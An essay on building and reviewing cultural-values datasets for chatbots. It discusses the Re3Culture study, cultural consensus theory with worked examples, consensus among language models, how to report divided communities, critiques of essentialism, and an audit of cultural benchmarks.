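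This is a reason to ask people to rank their values explicitly. The researchers used a language model to check whether participants' answers fitted their rankings, and it rated 95.3% as fitting. When the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking, it still rated 84.5% as fitting. The order therefore adds some information, but most answers are compatible with more than one order. The 95.3% is also partly due to quality control, because reviewers had sent back answers that didn't match the participants' rankings.

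### The gap between personal and perceived values

Yao and colleagues chart the gap between participants' own questionnaire answers and the answers they gave for their community, but they don't give a summary figure for it like the 0.306 for demographic groups. The same people gave both sets of answers, so differences in who took part can't explain the gap.

The gap matters because people may be wrong about what their neighbours value. Yao and colleagues warn that perceived community values can favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. If most Singaporean parents would be content with paid care but believe that other parents expect more, a dataset of perceived values will record a stricter norm than the parents themselves hold.

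Whether a developer needs perceived or personal values depends on what the user asks. Perceived values are the better guide if the daughter wants to know how her relatives will react, and personal values are better if she wants to know what people in her position think is right.

Re3Culture's rules may have widened the gap between community and personal answers to concrete questions. Reviewers looked more closely at participants whose two answers were very similar in 60% to 80% of cases, and sent work back if the share exceeded 80%. This catches people who copy one answer into the other box, but it also penalises anyone who shares the community's values on nearly everything. The questionnaires are better evidence that the gap exists because the rule didn't apply to them.

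Participants also always gave the community's view before their own. Some may have carried it over into their own answer, and others may have looked for a way to differ from it. Randomizing the order would have let the researchers measure either effect.

### Simulated community members

Language models can stand in for community members at a fraction of the cost of recruiting them, as in CAReDiO, the earlier project by some of the Re3Culture researchers. Re3Culture tested how well this works with general models (including GPT-5.6 Sol), five models developed for Japan, South Korea or Southeast Asia, and 22 versions of a Qwen model that the researchers had trained on existing cultural datasets. The models answered without a persona, as someone from the culture, or as a respondent with a particular demographic profile.

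Playing a role brought the models' answers closer to the human questionnaire answers, but random subsets of the participants were still closer. On concrete questions, playing a role didn't consistently help.

Simulated members also varied too little. Changing the age or region in the profile changed a model's answers less than real people's answers differed by age or region. The simulations resembled people aged 18 to 44 more than those aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. A developer who simulated 300 Singaporeans would therefore probably find much less disagreement than one who surveyed 300 real ones.

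In nearly all the cultures, the simulations were closer to perceived community values than to personal ones. This is partly because the instructions for playing someone from a culture told the models to answer from "values and social norms widely shared" there, which is close to the definition of a perceived community value. The instructions for demographic profiles asked for the respondent's personal view, so they provide a fairer test. A likely reason for any remaining bias is that models learn from what people write, and people write more about what their society expects than about their private doubts.

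### Problems with the design

Yao and colleagues measure how far other sources of data are from each country's full sample, and compare these distances with those of random subsets containing 20% to 80% of the participants. The subsets have an advantage, since everyone in them is also in the full sample. For a simple average, a random 80% subset will typically be only a third as far from the full sample as a fresh sample of the same size would be, and a 20% subset will be about four-fifths as far.

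Simulations and samples from other countries have no such overlap, so the comparison exaggerates how much worse they are. A simple fix is to split each country's participants at random, use one half as the reference and draw the subsets from the other. Comparing random subsets with demographic groups of similar size is fairer, because both overlap with the reference.

Language models also filtered the questions before any participant saw them. The pool drew on real chatbot conversations, social media, synthetic questions and the 699 statements that Pistilli and colleagues had labelled. The first filter removed questions that didn't require a value judgment. In a test on 100 questions, it removed 12 of the 55 that human judges thought required one. Later filters checked whether the situation in each question occurs in real life and whether it involves values from established theories.

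Another filter affects the results more directly. Models role-played people from the target culture and six others, and a question was kept only if their answers differed enough and participants then rated it as culturally distinctive. A question such as "Should I visit my father in hospital?" would probably be removed because the models would answer yes for every culture, yet a chatbot that answered no would be badly misaligned. Re3Culture therefore can't be used to measure how often the four cultures agree, and a developer who trains only on its questions may end up with a model that overstates disagreement between cultures.

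The researchers similarly derived the lists of values from 396 values that models produced, many while role-playing as people from 22 cultures. Real members could add to the lists, but simulated members had largely determined the initial versions. This is awkward because the researchers warn against using simulations in place of people.

The screening also left people out. The Indonesian care worker who lives with a neighbour's father may know more about elder care in Singapore than most citizens, but she probably identifies more with Indonesia and so would likely fail a test of sustained affiliation. Recent immigrants, people with two cultures and those who have drifted away from their community are also likely to fail, though some of them see the community's norms most clearly because they have to deal with them as outsiders. The other test was looser. People who had never used a language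 model could pass if they were somewhat familiar with the technology, but those with no familiarity were excluded, which might include the father in the story.

Reviewers also limited what participants who passed could report about the community. Taking the perspective of "a cultural expert", they sent back principles and community answers that represented only a very small minority. They accepted views held by an identifiable group and didn't apply this check to personal answers. The check was meant to remove errors and stereotypes, but it also gave reviewers some of the power that a community sample is meant to take away from experts.

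Yao and colleagues criticise alignment methods that take their targets from a few annotators or rule writers, but none of their five comparisons includes an expert panel, so the study doesn't show that a sample of community members does better than experts. They could have asked six specialists in each country to predict how participants would answer 50 of the questions. If the specialists had been as accurate as a fresh sample of 50 members, the case for recruiting hundreds would be weaker.

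### When a sample is the better choice

Surveying a sample is better than using an expert panel or a discussion group for finding out how common a view is, which groups hold it, and whether people's own values match what they think others expect. Experts can only estimate these things, and group discussion changes the opinions being measured.

But this requires many people to answer the same question. Re3Culture has 6,402 answers to 4,219 questions, so nearly half of the questions, if not more, have only one answer. It can show broad patterns across a topic but not how Singaporeans divide over one particular dilemma. If 100 people in each country had answered every question, the same effort would have covered only 16 questions. A developer has to choose between covering many situations with few answers each and covering a few situations with many answers each. For advice on caring for parents,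 where a bad answer could do real damage, a few well-chosen questions seem better.

Samples also represent small minorities poorly. A random sample of 342 people would include three or four members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Even with 30 members, an estimate that half the group holds a view would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Deliberately recruiting more members helps, but for a very small group, working with its own organisations is usually more practical.

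Counting opinions is the wrong way to answer questions of law, doctrine or history, because most people in a sample can be mistaken about what the Maintenance of Parents Act requires or what a ritual meant a century ago.

A survey is also poor at revealing considerations that its designers overlooked. Participants in Re3Culture could add a value, but people working alone from a ready-made list have little reason to question it. In CALMA, by contrast, the Indian group came up with its own dimensions, such as whether the assistant notices a false premise. So it makes sense to hold discussions and consult experts while writing the questions, and to survey a sample once the options include the views people hold.

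## Combining the answers and handling disagreement

When several people answer the same question, the developer has to decide what the dataset will record. In the story about the ageing father, three labels were "strong duty" and two were "some duty", so the developer kept "strong duty". A majority vote like this is the simplest way to combine answers. A developer can also average them, keep every label, or use cultural consensus theory, which estimates how much each informant knows and gives more weight to those who know more.

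### Votes, averages and individual labels

Majority vote works best when a question has a correct answer and people make their mistakes independently. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) trace the reasoning to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority is even more likely to pick it, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

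Whether Singaporean law lets parents claim maintenance is a question of this kind, but what a daughter owes her father is not, because the informants behind the two "some duty" labels may not be mistaken. Majority voting also discards the margin, since a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote both produce "strong duty".

An average keeps some information about the margin. If "no duty" counts as 0, "some duty" as 1 and "strong duty" as 2, the five labels average 1.6, while a unanimous "strong duty" would average 2. But an average can't always distinguish a community that agrees from one that is split. Ten people who all chose "some duty" would average 1, and so would ten people split evenly between "strong duty" and "no duty".

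Keeping individual labels, as PRISM and Re3Culture do, avoids both problems, and a developer can still calculate a vote or an average from them later. But this only postpones the decision, because a chatbot still has to say something to the daughter. Keeping every label also leaves careless answers alongside well-informed ones, with nothing to tell them apart.

### How cultural consensus theory works

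Researchers use cultural consensus theory when they know neither a group's answers nor which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) starts from the observation that people who know a subject tend to agree about it. If tennis players and people who have never played take a tennis quiz, the players' answers will mostly match, while the others will guess and so agree less often.

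The theory makes three assumptions.

1. Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
2. Informants answer independently, so they agree only because they know the answer or by luck.
3. An informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question, which means that all the questions are equally difficult.

An informant's competence, D, is the probability that he or she knows the group's answer. An informant who doesn't know it guesses at random among the L options and is right with probability 1/L. The probability of a correct answer is therefore:

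D + (1 − D)/L

On questions with five options, for example, an informant with a competence of 0.7 knows 70% of the answers and guesses another 6% correctly, for a total of 76%.

The researcher can't use this formula directly, because there is no answer key to mark anyone against. But the researcher can see how often two informants agree. If their competences are D₁ and D₂, both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/L. Altogether, they agree with probability:

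D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

If M is the observed rate of agreement, rearranging this gives D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1). One pair of informants gives only one equation with two unknowns, but three informants form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the first and second informants agree 86% of the time, the first and third 77%, and the second and third 74%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 gives 0.81, the square of the first informant's competence, so that competence is 0.9 and the others' are 0.8 and 0.6. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and Romney and colleagues find the best-fitting competences using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many correlations.

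The last step is to infer the answers. On a yes-or-no question, each informant's vote gets a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], where D is the informant's competence. The weight is 2.94 for a competence of 0.9, 1.10 for 0.5 and zero for someone who only guesses. For example, five informants might be asked whether a child has a strong duty to care for a parent. If three with a competence of 0.5 said yes and two with a competence of 0.9 said no, the inferred answer would be "no" with 93% confidence, even though most informants said yes.

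Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Competence estimated from agreement between students alone correlated at 0.93 with competence measured by marking their answers, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It got a question about who played Spartacus wrong because most students accepted that it was Burton, when it was Kirk Douglas.

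Knowing about Douglas would have made a student seem slightly less competent. In a quiz, checking the film would reveal this error, but there is no equivalent check on what a community values, and the theory cannot represent a dissenter who is right. Because competence measures agreement with the group, a reformer who rejects most of its norms will score as ignorant of them, even if she knows them well.

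The wording of the question matters because, according to Romney and colleagues, their model assumes shared beliefs, and individual preferences need a different kind of model. The theory therefore suits perceived community values better than personal ones. Most people in a community could know the answer to "Whom would relatives criticise if the father lived alone?", but "What would you do?" has no shared answer.

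### Testing for a single shared answer

Factor analysis also tests whether the group shares one set of answers. If the group does, a single factor, competence, should explain nearly all of the pattern of agreement. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and researchers often require it to be at least three times as large. Every informant should also have a positive score on the first factor. In the students' quiz, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

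An example from Guatemala shows how the test can correct experts. Susan Weller asked 24 people in a town to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not. Their answers clearly reflected shared knowledge. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation in their agreement and the second for 8%, average competence was 0.82, and all 24 gave the same answer for nine of the diseases.

She had also asked whether each disease needs a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that many writers had treated as a cultural belief throughout Latin America. The first two factors were almost equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. Romney and colleagues analysed the other 12 separately to look for a second culture, but those informants didn't share a set of answers either. A majority vote would still have produced a "hot" or "cold" label for nearly every disease, and a dataset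 could have presented those labels as Guatemalan beliefs.

The test is worse at detecting disagreement about only a few questions. Suppose a community splits 60 to 40, everyone is equally competent, and the two groups share the same answers to 36 of 40 questions but give opposite answers to the other four. Ignoring chance variation, the first factor would still be about nine times as large as the second. Even if the groups disagreed on ten questions, it would be slightly more than three times as large, which is enough to pass.

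The smaller group would then seem a little less competent, and the larger group's answers would be taken as the community's. If those four questions were about daughters and the other 36 about festivals, the test would have missed the most important disagreement. Romney and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the answer to any one question. A developer should therefore check how people divided on each question, even when the dataset as a whole passes the test.

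### How many informants are enough

Romney and colleagues calculated the smallest number of informants needed to settle at least 95% of a set of true-or-false questions. The table gives this number for three levels of confidence.

| Average competence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Romney and colleagues contrast these small numbers with advice in psychological testing to use 300 to 1,000 people. Their method needs far fewer because its assumptions are strict and it is designed to find one correct answer to questions on which people largely agree. The published table doesn't go below a competence of 0.5, since a group that agrees so little probably doesn't fit the model.

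With a competence of 0.5, each informant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and a majority of nine is right about 95% of the time. The table still lists 17 informants as necessary for 95% confidence, because that level applies to each individual answer. A vote of five to four gives only 75% confidence, the same as asking one person. Reaching 95% takes a vote of at least six to three, which nine informants would produce on about 83% of questions.

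Romney and colleagues found that it took about five true-or-false questions to match the reliability of one question that people answered in their own words. Two people rarely write the same wrong answer by chance, so matching written answers are better evidence of knowledge than matching true-or-false answers.

These numbers hold only if the informants are independent. If nine experts took their answers from the same textbook, the panel would be right only as often as the textbook. The factor test wouldn't reveal this, because the experts' perfect agreement would look the same as perfect competence.

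### A community that divides 60 to 40

The panel sizes are also valid only if the informants come from the whole group. Suppose 60% of a community would say a daughter should stay with her father and 40% would say she may go. Each member reports their own side's answer correctly 75% of the time. A developer recruits nine experts, all from the 60%.

A majority of this panel will answer "stay" about 95% of the time, as if the whole community agreed. The experts do share a single answer, so they will also pass the test for one. But their agreement is no evidence about anyone outside the panel, and adding more experts from the same part of the community would only make the result look more certain.

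If the developer instead draws nine people at random from the whole community, each has a 55% chance of saying "stay". This combines a 45% chance of drawing someone from the larger part who answers correctly with a 10% chance of drawing someone from the smaller part who answers incorrectly. A majority of the nine would say "stay" only about 62% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 47% of the time, so the label in the dataset would depend mostly on who was drawn.

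The narrow panel therefore looks much more reliable than the representative one, and a developer who judges panels by consistency will choose the wrong one. A random panel would need about 270 people to identify the larger side's answer 95% of the time. A panel that size would also give the developer a good estimate of the split, which is more useful than knowing which side is larger.

Small panels can miss a split even when the developer recruits fairly. Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar subjects with as few as four informants. But four people drawn at random from this community would all belong to the larger group 13% of the time. If the community were split 80 to 20, they would all belong to the larger group 41% of the time.

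### Consensus among language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus theory to ask whether language models agree with one another as much as people do. They compared ten models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries on 146 questions in 12 domains. For each country, each model answered as someone from that country under six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers.

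They divided the countries by ethnic diversity into "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and "multi-culture" (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They then calculated one set of consensus answers for the people and another for the models, and counted how often the two matched. They also compared how much of the variation in answers the first factor explained for the people and for the models. If it explained more for the models, the models agreed with one another more closely than people did.

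| Domain | Matching answers, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Extra agreement among models, single-culture | Extra agreement among models, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +17.6 points | +16.7 points |
| Perceptions of corruption | 88% | 80% | +12.1 points | +22.8 points |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15.0 points | +20.2 points |
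| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −30.5 points | −3.1 points |

Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed on them too strongly ("consensus inflation"). On science and technology, and on economic values, the models agreed with one another, but often on answers that differed from people's (a "heterogeneity gap"). On happiness in the single-culture countries, the models neither matched people's answers nor agreed with one another as much as people did (a "consensus gap").

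Consensus inflation is the hardest of these to notice, because models would score high on a test that checks only for the most typical answer. In some domains, the models had higher competence scores than the human respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that this doesn't mean the models know the culture better. A model that always gives the typical answer will agree with the group more than most of its members do, so it can get a high competence score by repeating a stereotype.

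The size of the inflation is uncertain, however. The 60 sets of answers came from ten models, half of them versions of Qwen, and each model answered at temperature zero, a setting that removes random variation. A model's six sets of answers to reworded prompts aren't independent, so counting them separately raises the measured agreement. Having few questions, as in the corruption domain with only five, makes this worse, because ten respondents who answered five questions at random would seem to agree more than a thousand who did the same.

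This can't be the whole explanation, because the models agreed less than people did on happiness. Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each prompt and each model separately, and still found that domain influenced the results most. But every model they tested is more than a year old, so the figures are for an earlier generation.

Two of the comparisons between domains also need care. An exact match is harder on the science questions, which have ten possible answers, than on the corruption questions, which have four. The sample questions on happiness are about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime. People in Japan or Germany may agree on these because few of them are poor, so the widest gap in the table concerns living conditions more than values.

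Pothugunta and Lalor's scoring also changes the original method by ignoring whether an informant's score on the first factor is positive or negative. Someone who consistently contradicts the group can therefore count as highly competent, although the original method would treat such disagreement as a sign that the group doesn't share one set of answers.

The problem of related informants is even clearer in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026). Its researchers had a model play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed the test for a single culture, and with one model the first factor was typically 23 times as large as the second. The researchers conclude that the four personas in each panel share one coherent consensus. They do share one, but because the same model produced all four sets of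 answers, it could be the model's consensus as easily as the country's.

### Models with several shared answers

When a group fails the test, a developer can use a version of the theory that allows more than one set of answers. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) assigns each informant to one of several cultures and estimates each culture's answers. The number of large factors suggests how many cultures there are. In a simulation of 45 informants from three cultures answering 30 questions, three factors were large and the rest were small.

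*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the theory to rating scales. Its model also drops the assumption that all questions are equally difficult, and it adjusts for people who favour one end of a scale or avoid the extremes. *The interval truth model* (Kloft, 2024) lets the shared answer be a range, which would suit a question like "How often should a daughter abroad phone her father?" A community might agree that anything from daily to weekly is acceptable without preferring one frequency.

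Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used a model that infers the number of cultures from people's answers. They applied it to a 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI, including how much they trusted various bodies to regulate it. The model found four groups with shared answers, made up of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. Treating the whole sample as one culture would have hidden the group of 218, which was consistently more negative about AI than the others, and the group of 166, which was consistently more positive.

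These groups come from a statistical model, and the people in them may not see themselves as a community. The two smallest groups might also differ from the others partly in how their members use a rating scale, although the model is designed to correct for this. A developer should check whether the groups reappear in a second sample before naming them in a dataset.

The model of Anders and colleagues also places each informant in only one culture. A woman may agree with her parents' generation about funerals and with her colleagues about careers, and her answer to the question about the ageing father could draw on both groups' views. Fitting the model separately to each topic would be safer than sorting people once for all topics.

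All these versions still need many people to answer the same questions, so they can't be used on most of Re3Culture, where a typical question has one or two answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) points out that the standard theory treats every question separately, so it can't use answers to one question to predict answers to a very similar one. The paper's alternative uses a neural network trained on other material to represent each question's subject numerically, and predicts each group's answers to questions nobody has asked. This saves effort, but if the network has learned a stereotype about a community, the predicted answers could repeat it.

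### Reporting a split or deciding it

Once a developer knows that a community is divided, what to do about it depends on what the dataset is for, and statistics can't settle the choice. Pothugunta and Lalor quote an earlier study of models and national opinion, which found it "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion."

If the dataset describes a community, it should report the split. The entry on the ageing father could record that about 60% of informants thought relatives would expect the daughter to stay and 40% thought they would accept her going. It could also give the number of informants and how the developer found them. Raw votes can understate the larger side. In the example of the divided community, mistakes turn a 60–40 split into a 55–45 vote. A developer who knows the informants' competence can correct for this by subtracting 25 from the 55% and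 doubling the result, which gives 60%.

A chatbot trained on such an entry could tell the daughter that families differ and ask what hers expects, which is better advice than either majority view. It might still learn to give a single answer, because Zhang and colleagues found that training can remove variety even when the data contain it. The developer therefore needs to check the chatbot's replies as well as the dataset.

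Sometimes the developer has to decide, because a filter either blocks a reply or lets it through. The annotators in Singapore also had only two choices, "harmful" or "not harmful". The developer could block a reply if a majority of informants consider it harmful, if a smaller share such as a quarter do, or if most of the people it describes do. A low threshold protects small groups from replies that the majority doesn't mind, but it lets a small group prevent everyone else from getting an answer. It is best to choose the rule before seeing the votes, because afterwards it is easy to favour the one that gives the result the developer wanted.

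Questions of fact are different, because the majority can be wrong. McCoy and Prelec ask people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version of their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of informants say Singaporean parents have no legal claim on their children, but on average informants predict that 80% will say so. The method would choose the other answer, because some people evidently know something they don't expect others to know.

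This method works because the law exists regardless of what people think of it. It shouldn't be used for questions like what a daughter owes her father, because a view of her duty doesn't become more likely to be true by being unexpectedly popular. Its popularity may instead mean that people have misjudged what their neighbours think, which is worth recording in the entry.

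## Checking whether the dataset makes values look fixed and uniform

Reporting that a community divides 60 to 40 over a daughter's duty is better than recording only one side, but careless wording can still mislead. For example, "Singaporeans are torn between duty and career" presents a split found in one set of interviews as a trait of the whole nation. A reviewer therefore has to check both how the developer combined the answers and how the entries describe people.

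### What gets lost in generalising

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued in *Writing against Culture* (1991) that the concept of culture tends to make differences between groups look fixed. The concept was supposed to let anthropologists describe these differences without treating them as innate, because people learn a culture and can change it. But when researchers generalise from what particular people said, they understate the differences between those people and leave out their doubts, arguments and changing circumstances. She calls the misleading effects homogeneity, coherence and timelessness.

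Her fieldwork in a Bedouin community in Egypt shows how much a uniform account of values can leave out. The same individuals talked about relationships in two contradictory ways, using a language of honour and modesty in some settings and a poetry of vulnerability and attachment in others. The community also had two main ways of responding to a death. Men spoke of God's will, following Islamic tradition, while women performed ritual laments, and this difference helped to justify men's power over women. A dataset builder who recorded only the religious response would have missed the women's laments, and asking each person for a single ranking of values might have captured only the ranking that suited the interview.

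Abu-Lughod proposes writing about particular people instead. A researcher could describe how one man and his three wives live with the arrangement, what they argue about and how each explains it, rather than state that a people "are polygamous". She wants such accounts to supplement other kinds of anthropology, not replace them. A few such cases are too few to train a model on, but a developer could store them alongside the general statement so that a reviewer can see what the statement leaves out.

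### What is wrong with essentialism

"Essentialism" is often just an insult, as the political theorist Phillips (2010) notes in *What's wrong with essentialism?*, so she separates four things people mean by it:

- attributing a trait to everyone in a category, as in "Asians are community oriented";
- attributing the trait to the category itself, so that "their culture" becomes the explanation for what people do;
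- treating a large and varied collection of people, such as "the working class", as a single political actor;
- policing membership, as in "you're not really working class if you like opera".

She considers policing the most clearly wrong. Over-generalising is more a matter of degree, because nobody can analyse a society without generalising. But allowing for exceptions isn't enough to excuse a generalisation, because people who firmly believe that women are caring will admit that some aren't and still treat the next woman they meet as caring.

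As an example of the damage this can do, Phillips cites several European countries that have refused entry to spouses from outside the European Union until the couple reach a set age, in some cases 21 or 24, on the grounds that this protects young people from forced marriage. She accepts that some of these marriages are forced, and she thinks social workers may reasonably use a list of risk factors, but she objects to treating all such marriages as suspect. A chatbot could make the same mistake by treating every young woman from a minority who mentions her engagement as a victim of forced marriage.

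She also draws on Uma Narayan's *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998). Narayan noticed that feminists who had stopped generalising about all women sometimes began to generalise about "Western" and "Third World" women instead. A developer who replaces one American default with a separate default for each country may repeat that mistake on a smaller scale. Narayan accepts some generalisations but asks people to examine "both their empirical accuracy and their political utility or risk", which is a workable standard for a dataset.

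### Four faults in one sentence

The four faults that matter most when reviewing a dataset entry can all appear in one sentence, such as "Unlike Westerners, Singaporeans have always looked after their parents at home, because that is what being Singaporean means."

| Fault | Words that introduce it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| All members agree | "Singaporeans" | Give the number of informants and how they divided |
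| The trait defines the group | "because that is what being Singaporean means" | Delete the clause, and define the group by citizenship or residence |
| The trait does not change | "have always" | Give the date of the interviews |
| The trait sets the group apart | "Unlike Westerners" | Delete the comparison, or ask the same question elsewhere and give both results |

If the interviews with the five informants from the story about the ageing father had taken place in March 2026, the entry would read: "In March 2026, three of five informants in Singapore reported that people there see a strong duty to look after an ageing parent, and two reported a weaker one." This wording is duller and makes it obvious how little evidence there is, but it doesn't make the five informants representative.

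The claim that a trait defines a group is easy to overlook because it can seem like praise. But if caring for parents at home makes someone Singaporean, a woman who pays for a nursing home becomes less Singaporean, and her answer no longer counts as evidence about the community. A developer doesn't need a shared value to define a group. Iris Marion Young, whose work Phillips discusses, suggested that women form a "series", meaning they face some of the same social structures without necessarily sharing an identity. Stone (2004), in *Essentialism and Anti-Essentialism in Feminist Philosophy*, argues similarly that women can be identified as a group by a shared history, even if they don't understand or experience femininity in the same way. Adult children in Singapore could likewise be grouped by the Maintenance of Parents Act, which applies to all of them regardless of their views on it.

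A comparison can mislead even when what it says about the community is accurate. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp criticises people who present the subordination of women as integral only to certain cultures. A dataset can give this impression without any explicit comparison if its entry on Singapore mentions pressure on daughters and its American entries never do. Flattering comparisons have the same problem. Abu-Lughod gives the example of appeals to the spirituality of Hindu India against the materialism of the West, which reverse the colonial ranking but keep the rigid division.

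Making a community's values look fixed and uniform can have serious consequences. *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* examines the argument that American intervention in Afghanistan would liberate Afghan women, and objects to letting a simple image of "the Muslim woman" obscure complicated history and politics.

### How wrong a ten-year-old label can be

American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how quickly a value can change. In Gallup's polls, 40% of Americans in 2009 thought same-sex marriages should be legally valid, and 57% thought they shouldn't. By 2019, 63% were in favour and 36% against.

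A developer who recorded the percentage in 2009 would have been wrong by 23 points ten years later. Recording only the majority's answer would have been worse, because a chatbot trained to give that answer would have agreed with 57% of Americans in 2009 but only 36% in 2019. The label would have been out of date by 2011, when Gallup first found a majority in favour.

This is an extreme case, and most values change more slowly. Even on this question, support rose only from 60% to 68% between 2015 and 2025, so a majority label from 2015 would still have been right in 2025. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a label's age alone whether it is wrong, but needs to know the age to consider whether the label might be out of date.

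### An audit of cultural benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for related faults in existing benchmarks and published a table of the faults they found in each. The table has 21 rows, although they report 20 benchmarks. The counts below are based on the 21 rows.

| Fault | What it means | Benchmarks with the fault, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | The material reflects sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban | 20 |
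| Annotators as representatives | A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Rating scales or two-way choices replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Nation as culture | A country counts as one culture | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The most common answer counts as correct | 6 |
| Lack of context | Questions leave out history and circumstances | 4 |

All six benchmarks that assume consensus also simplify moral reasoning, so those two rows largely overlap. One of the paper's main criticisms is of benchmarks that treat culture as static, but none of the six faults directly covers whether a benchmark dates its entries.

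The sample can't show how common these faults are. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand from well-known public datasets to cover different kinds of task, and they don't claim the selection is representative. They left out PRISM and two other datasets that they credit with significant progress on these problems. In an earlier version of the paper, they also said they chose the datasets because experts or native annotators had contributed to many of them and made them "high-quality, culturally nuanced", but they then criticized how most of the same datasets used annotators.

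They also defined the faults and judged the benchmarks themselves, and some of their judgments are doubtful. In the text, they fault LLM-GLOBE for its use of annotators, and BBQ and CASA for lacking context, but they don't mark any of the three for these faults in the table. If the table matched the text, those counts would rise to 17 and 6. They also mark CIVICS for platform bias, though its sources included governments and news agencies. Another row lists CoCo-LM, but the name and citation belong to a method for pretraining language models, not a cultural benchmark.

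Critics can also disagree about a single dataset, such as BLEnD, a collection of questions about everyday life in 16 countries or regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues praise it as progress and don't mark it as assuming consensus. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) criticise it for asking questions such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Such questions invite generic sentences, which are statements about a group with no number attached, like "Italians are good skiers". Generic sentences allow exceptions, so no single counterexample refutes them, and people will disagree about which ones are true. Branco, Silva and colleagues also found a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it, apparently because the builders of BLEnD reused one country's questions for others.

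The audit is best read as a set of well-argued objections. It would become a measurement only if a second team scored the same benchmarks without seeing the first team's table.

### What the audit recommends

AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of a project, from defining the problem to evaluating the model. Annotators should be able to give graded answers, tell stories and explain their choices. Dataset builders should map disputes within a community instead of removing them, let the community identify which disputes matter, and repeat the annotation later to see whether views have changed.

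They also suggest comparing how people use a concept such as kinship in legal, religious, activist and everyday settings. In the ageing father example, a developer could check whether "duty" means the same thing in a law, a sermon, a campaign and a family argument.

Their position paper argues for these changes without testing them. More context and explanations should help a reviewer, but someone still has to reduce the material to a form a developer can train on, and a detailed story could end up labeled only "strong duty".

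### What training can add

A model trained on a carefully worded dataset may still generalise too broadly about people in a group. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers became less varied after training, but that isn't direct evidence of stereotyping, which would require a model to apply a group's answer to individuals it doesn't fit.

An experiment by Branco and colleagues suggests another way training can narrow a model's answers. They wrote 327 factual questions about Portugal without naming the country, then gave them to Llama models and to Gervásio, a version of Llama trained further on European Portuguese. They asked each question alone, then repeated it with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

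| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gervásio, 70 billion parameters | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 9.8% | 40.4% |
| Gervásio, 8 billion parameters | 11.3% | 38.5% |

Branco and colleagues take the 14-point gap between the larger models as evidence that their questions detect cultural alignment. But the gap disappears once both models are told which country to assume. The extra training seems to have changed which country the larger model assumes the user is from more than how well it can answer questions about Portugal. That assumption helps a user in Lisbon, but a Brazilian who asks in Portuguese could get an answer for the wrong country. The questions were about facts and the models are well behind current ones, so the result is only suggestive for values.

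To test for stereotyping directly, a developer could describe to the chatbot a daughter who has a 78-year-old father and a job offer abroad, and change only her nationality. If the chatbot advises the Singaporean to stay in 80% of conversations and the Canadian in 20%, while informants in the two countries differ by only 15 points on whether she should stay, the chatbot is exaggerating the difference. Running the same test before and after training on the dataset would show whether the dataset contributed. The developer should repeat the test with the daughter's brother in her place.

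Exaggerating differences between groups can also affect the people in them. Phillips reports an experiment in which men did better than women on a maths test in a group told beforehand that it was biased by gender, but there was no significant difference in a group told it was neutral. Later attempts to reproduce similar effects have had mixed results, so it is unclear how far this result generalises.

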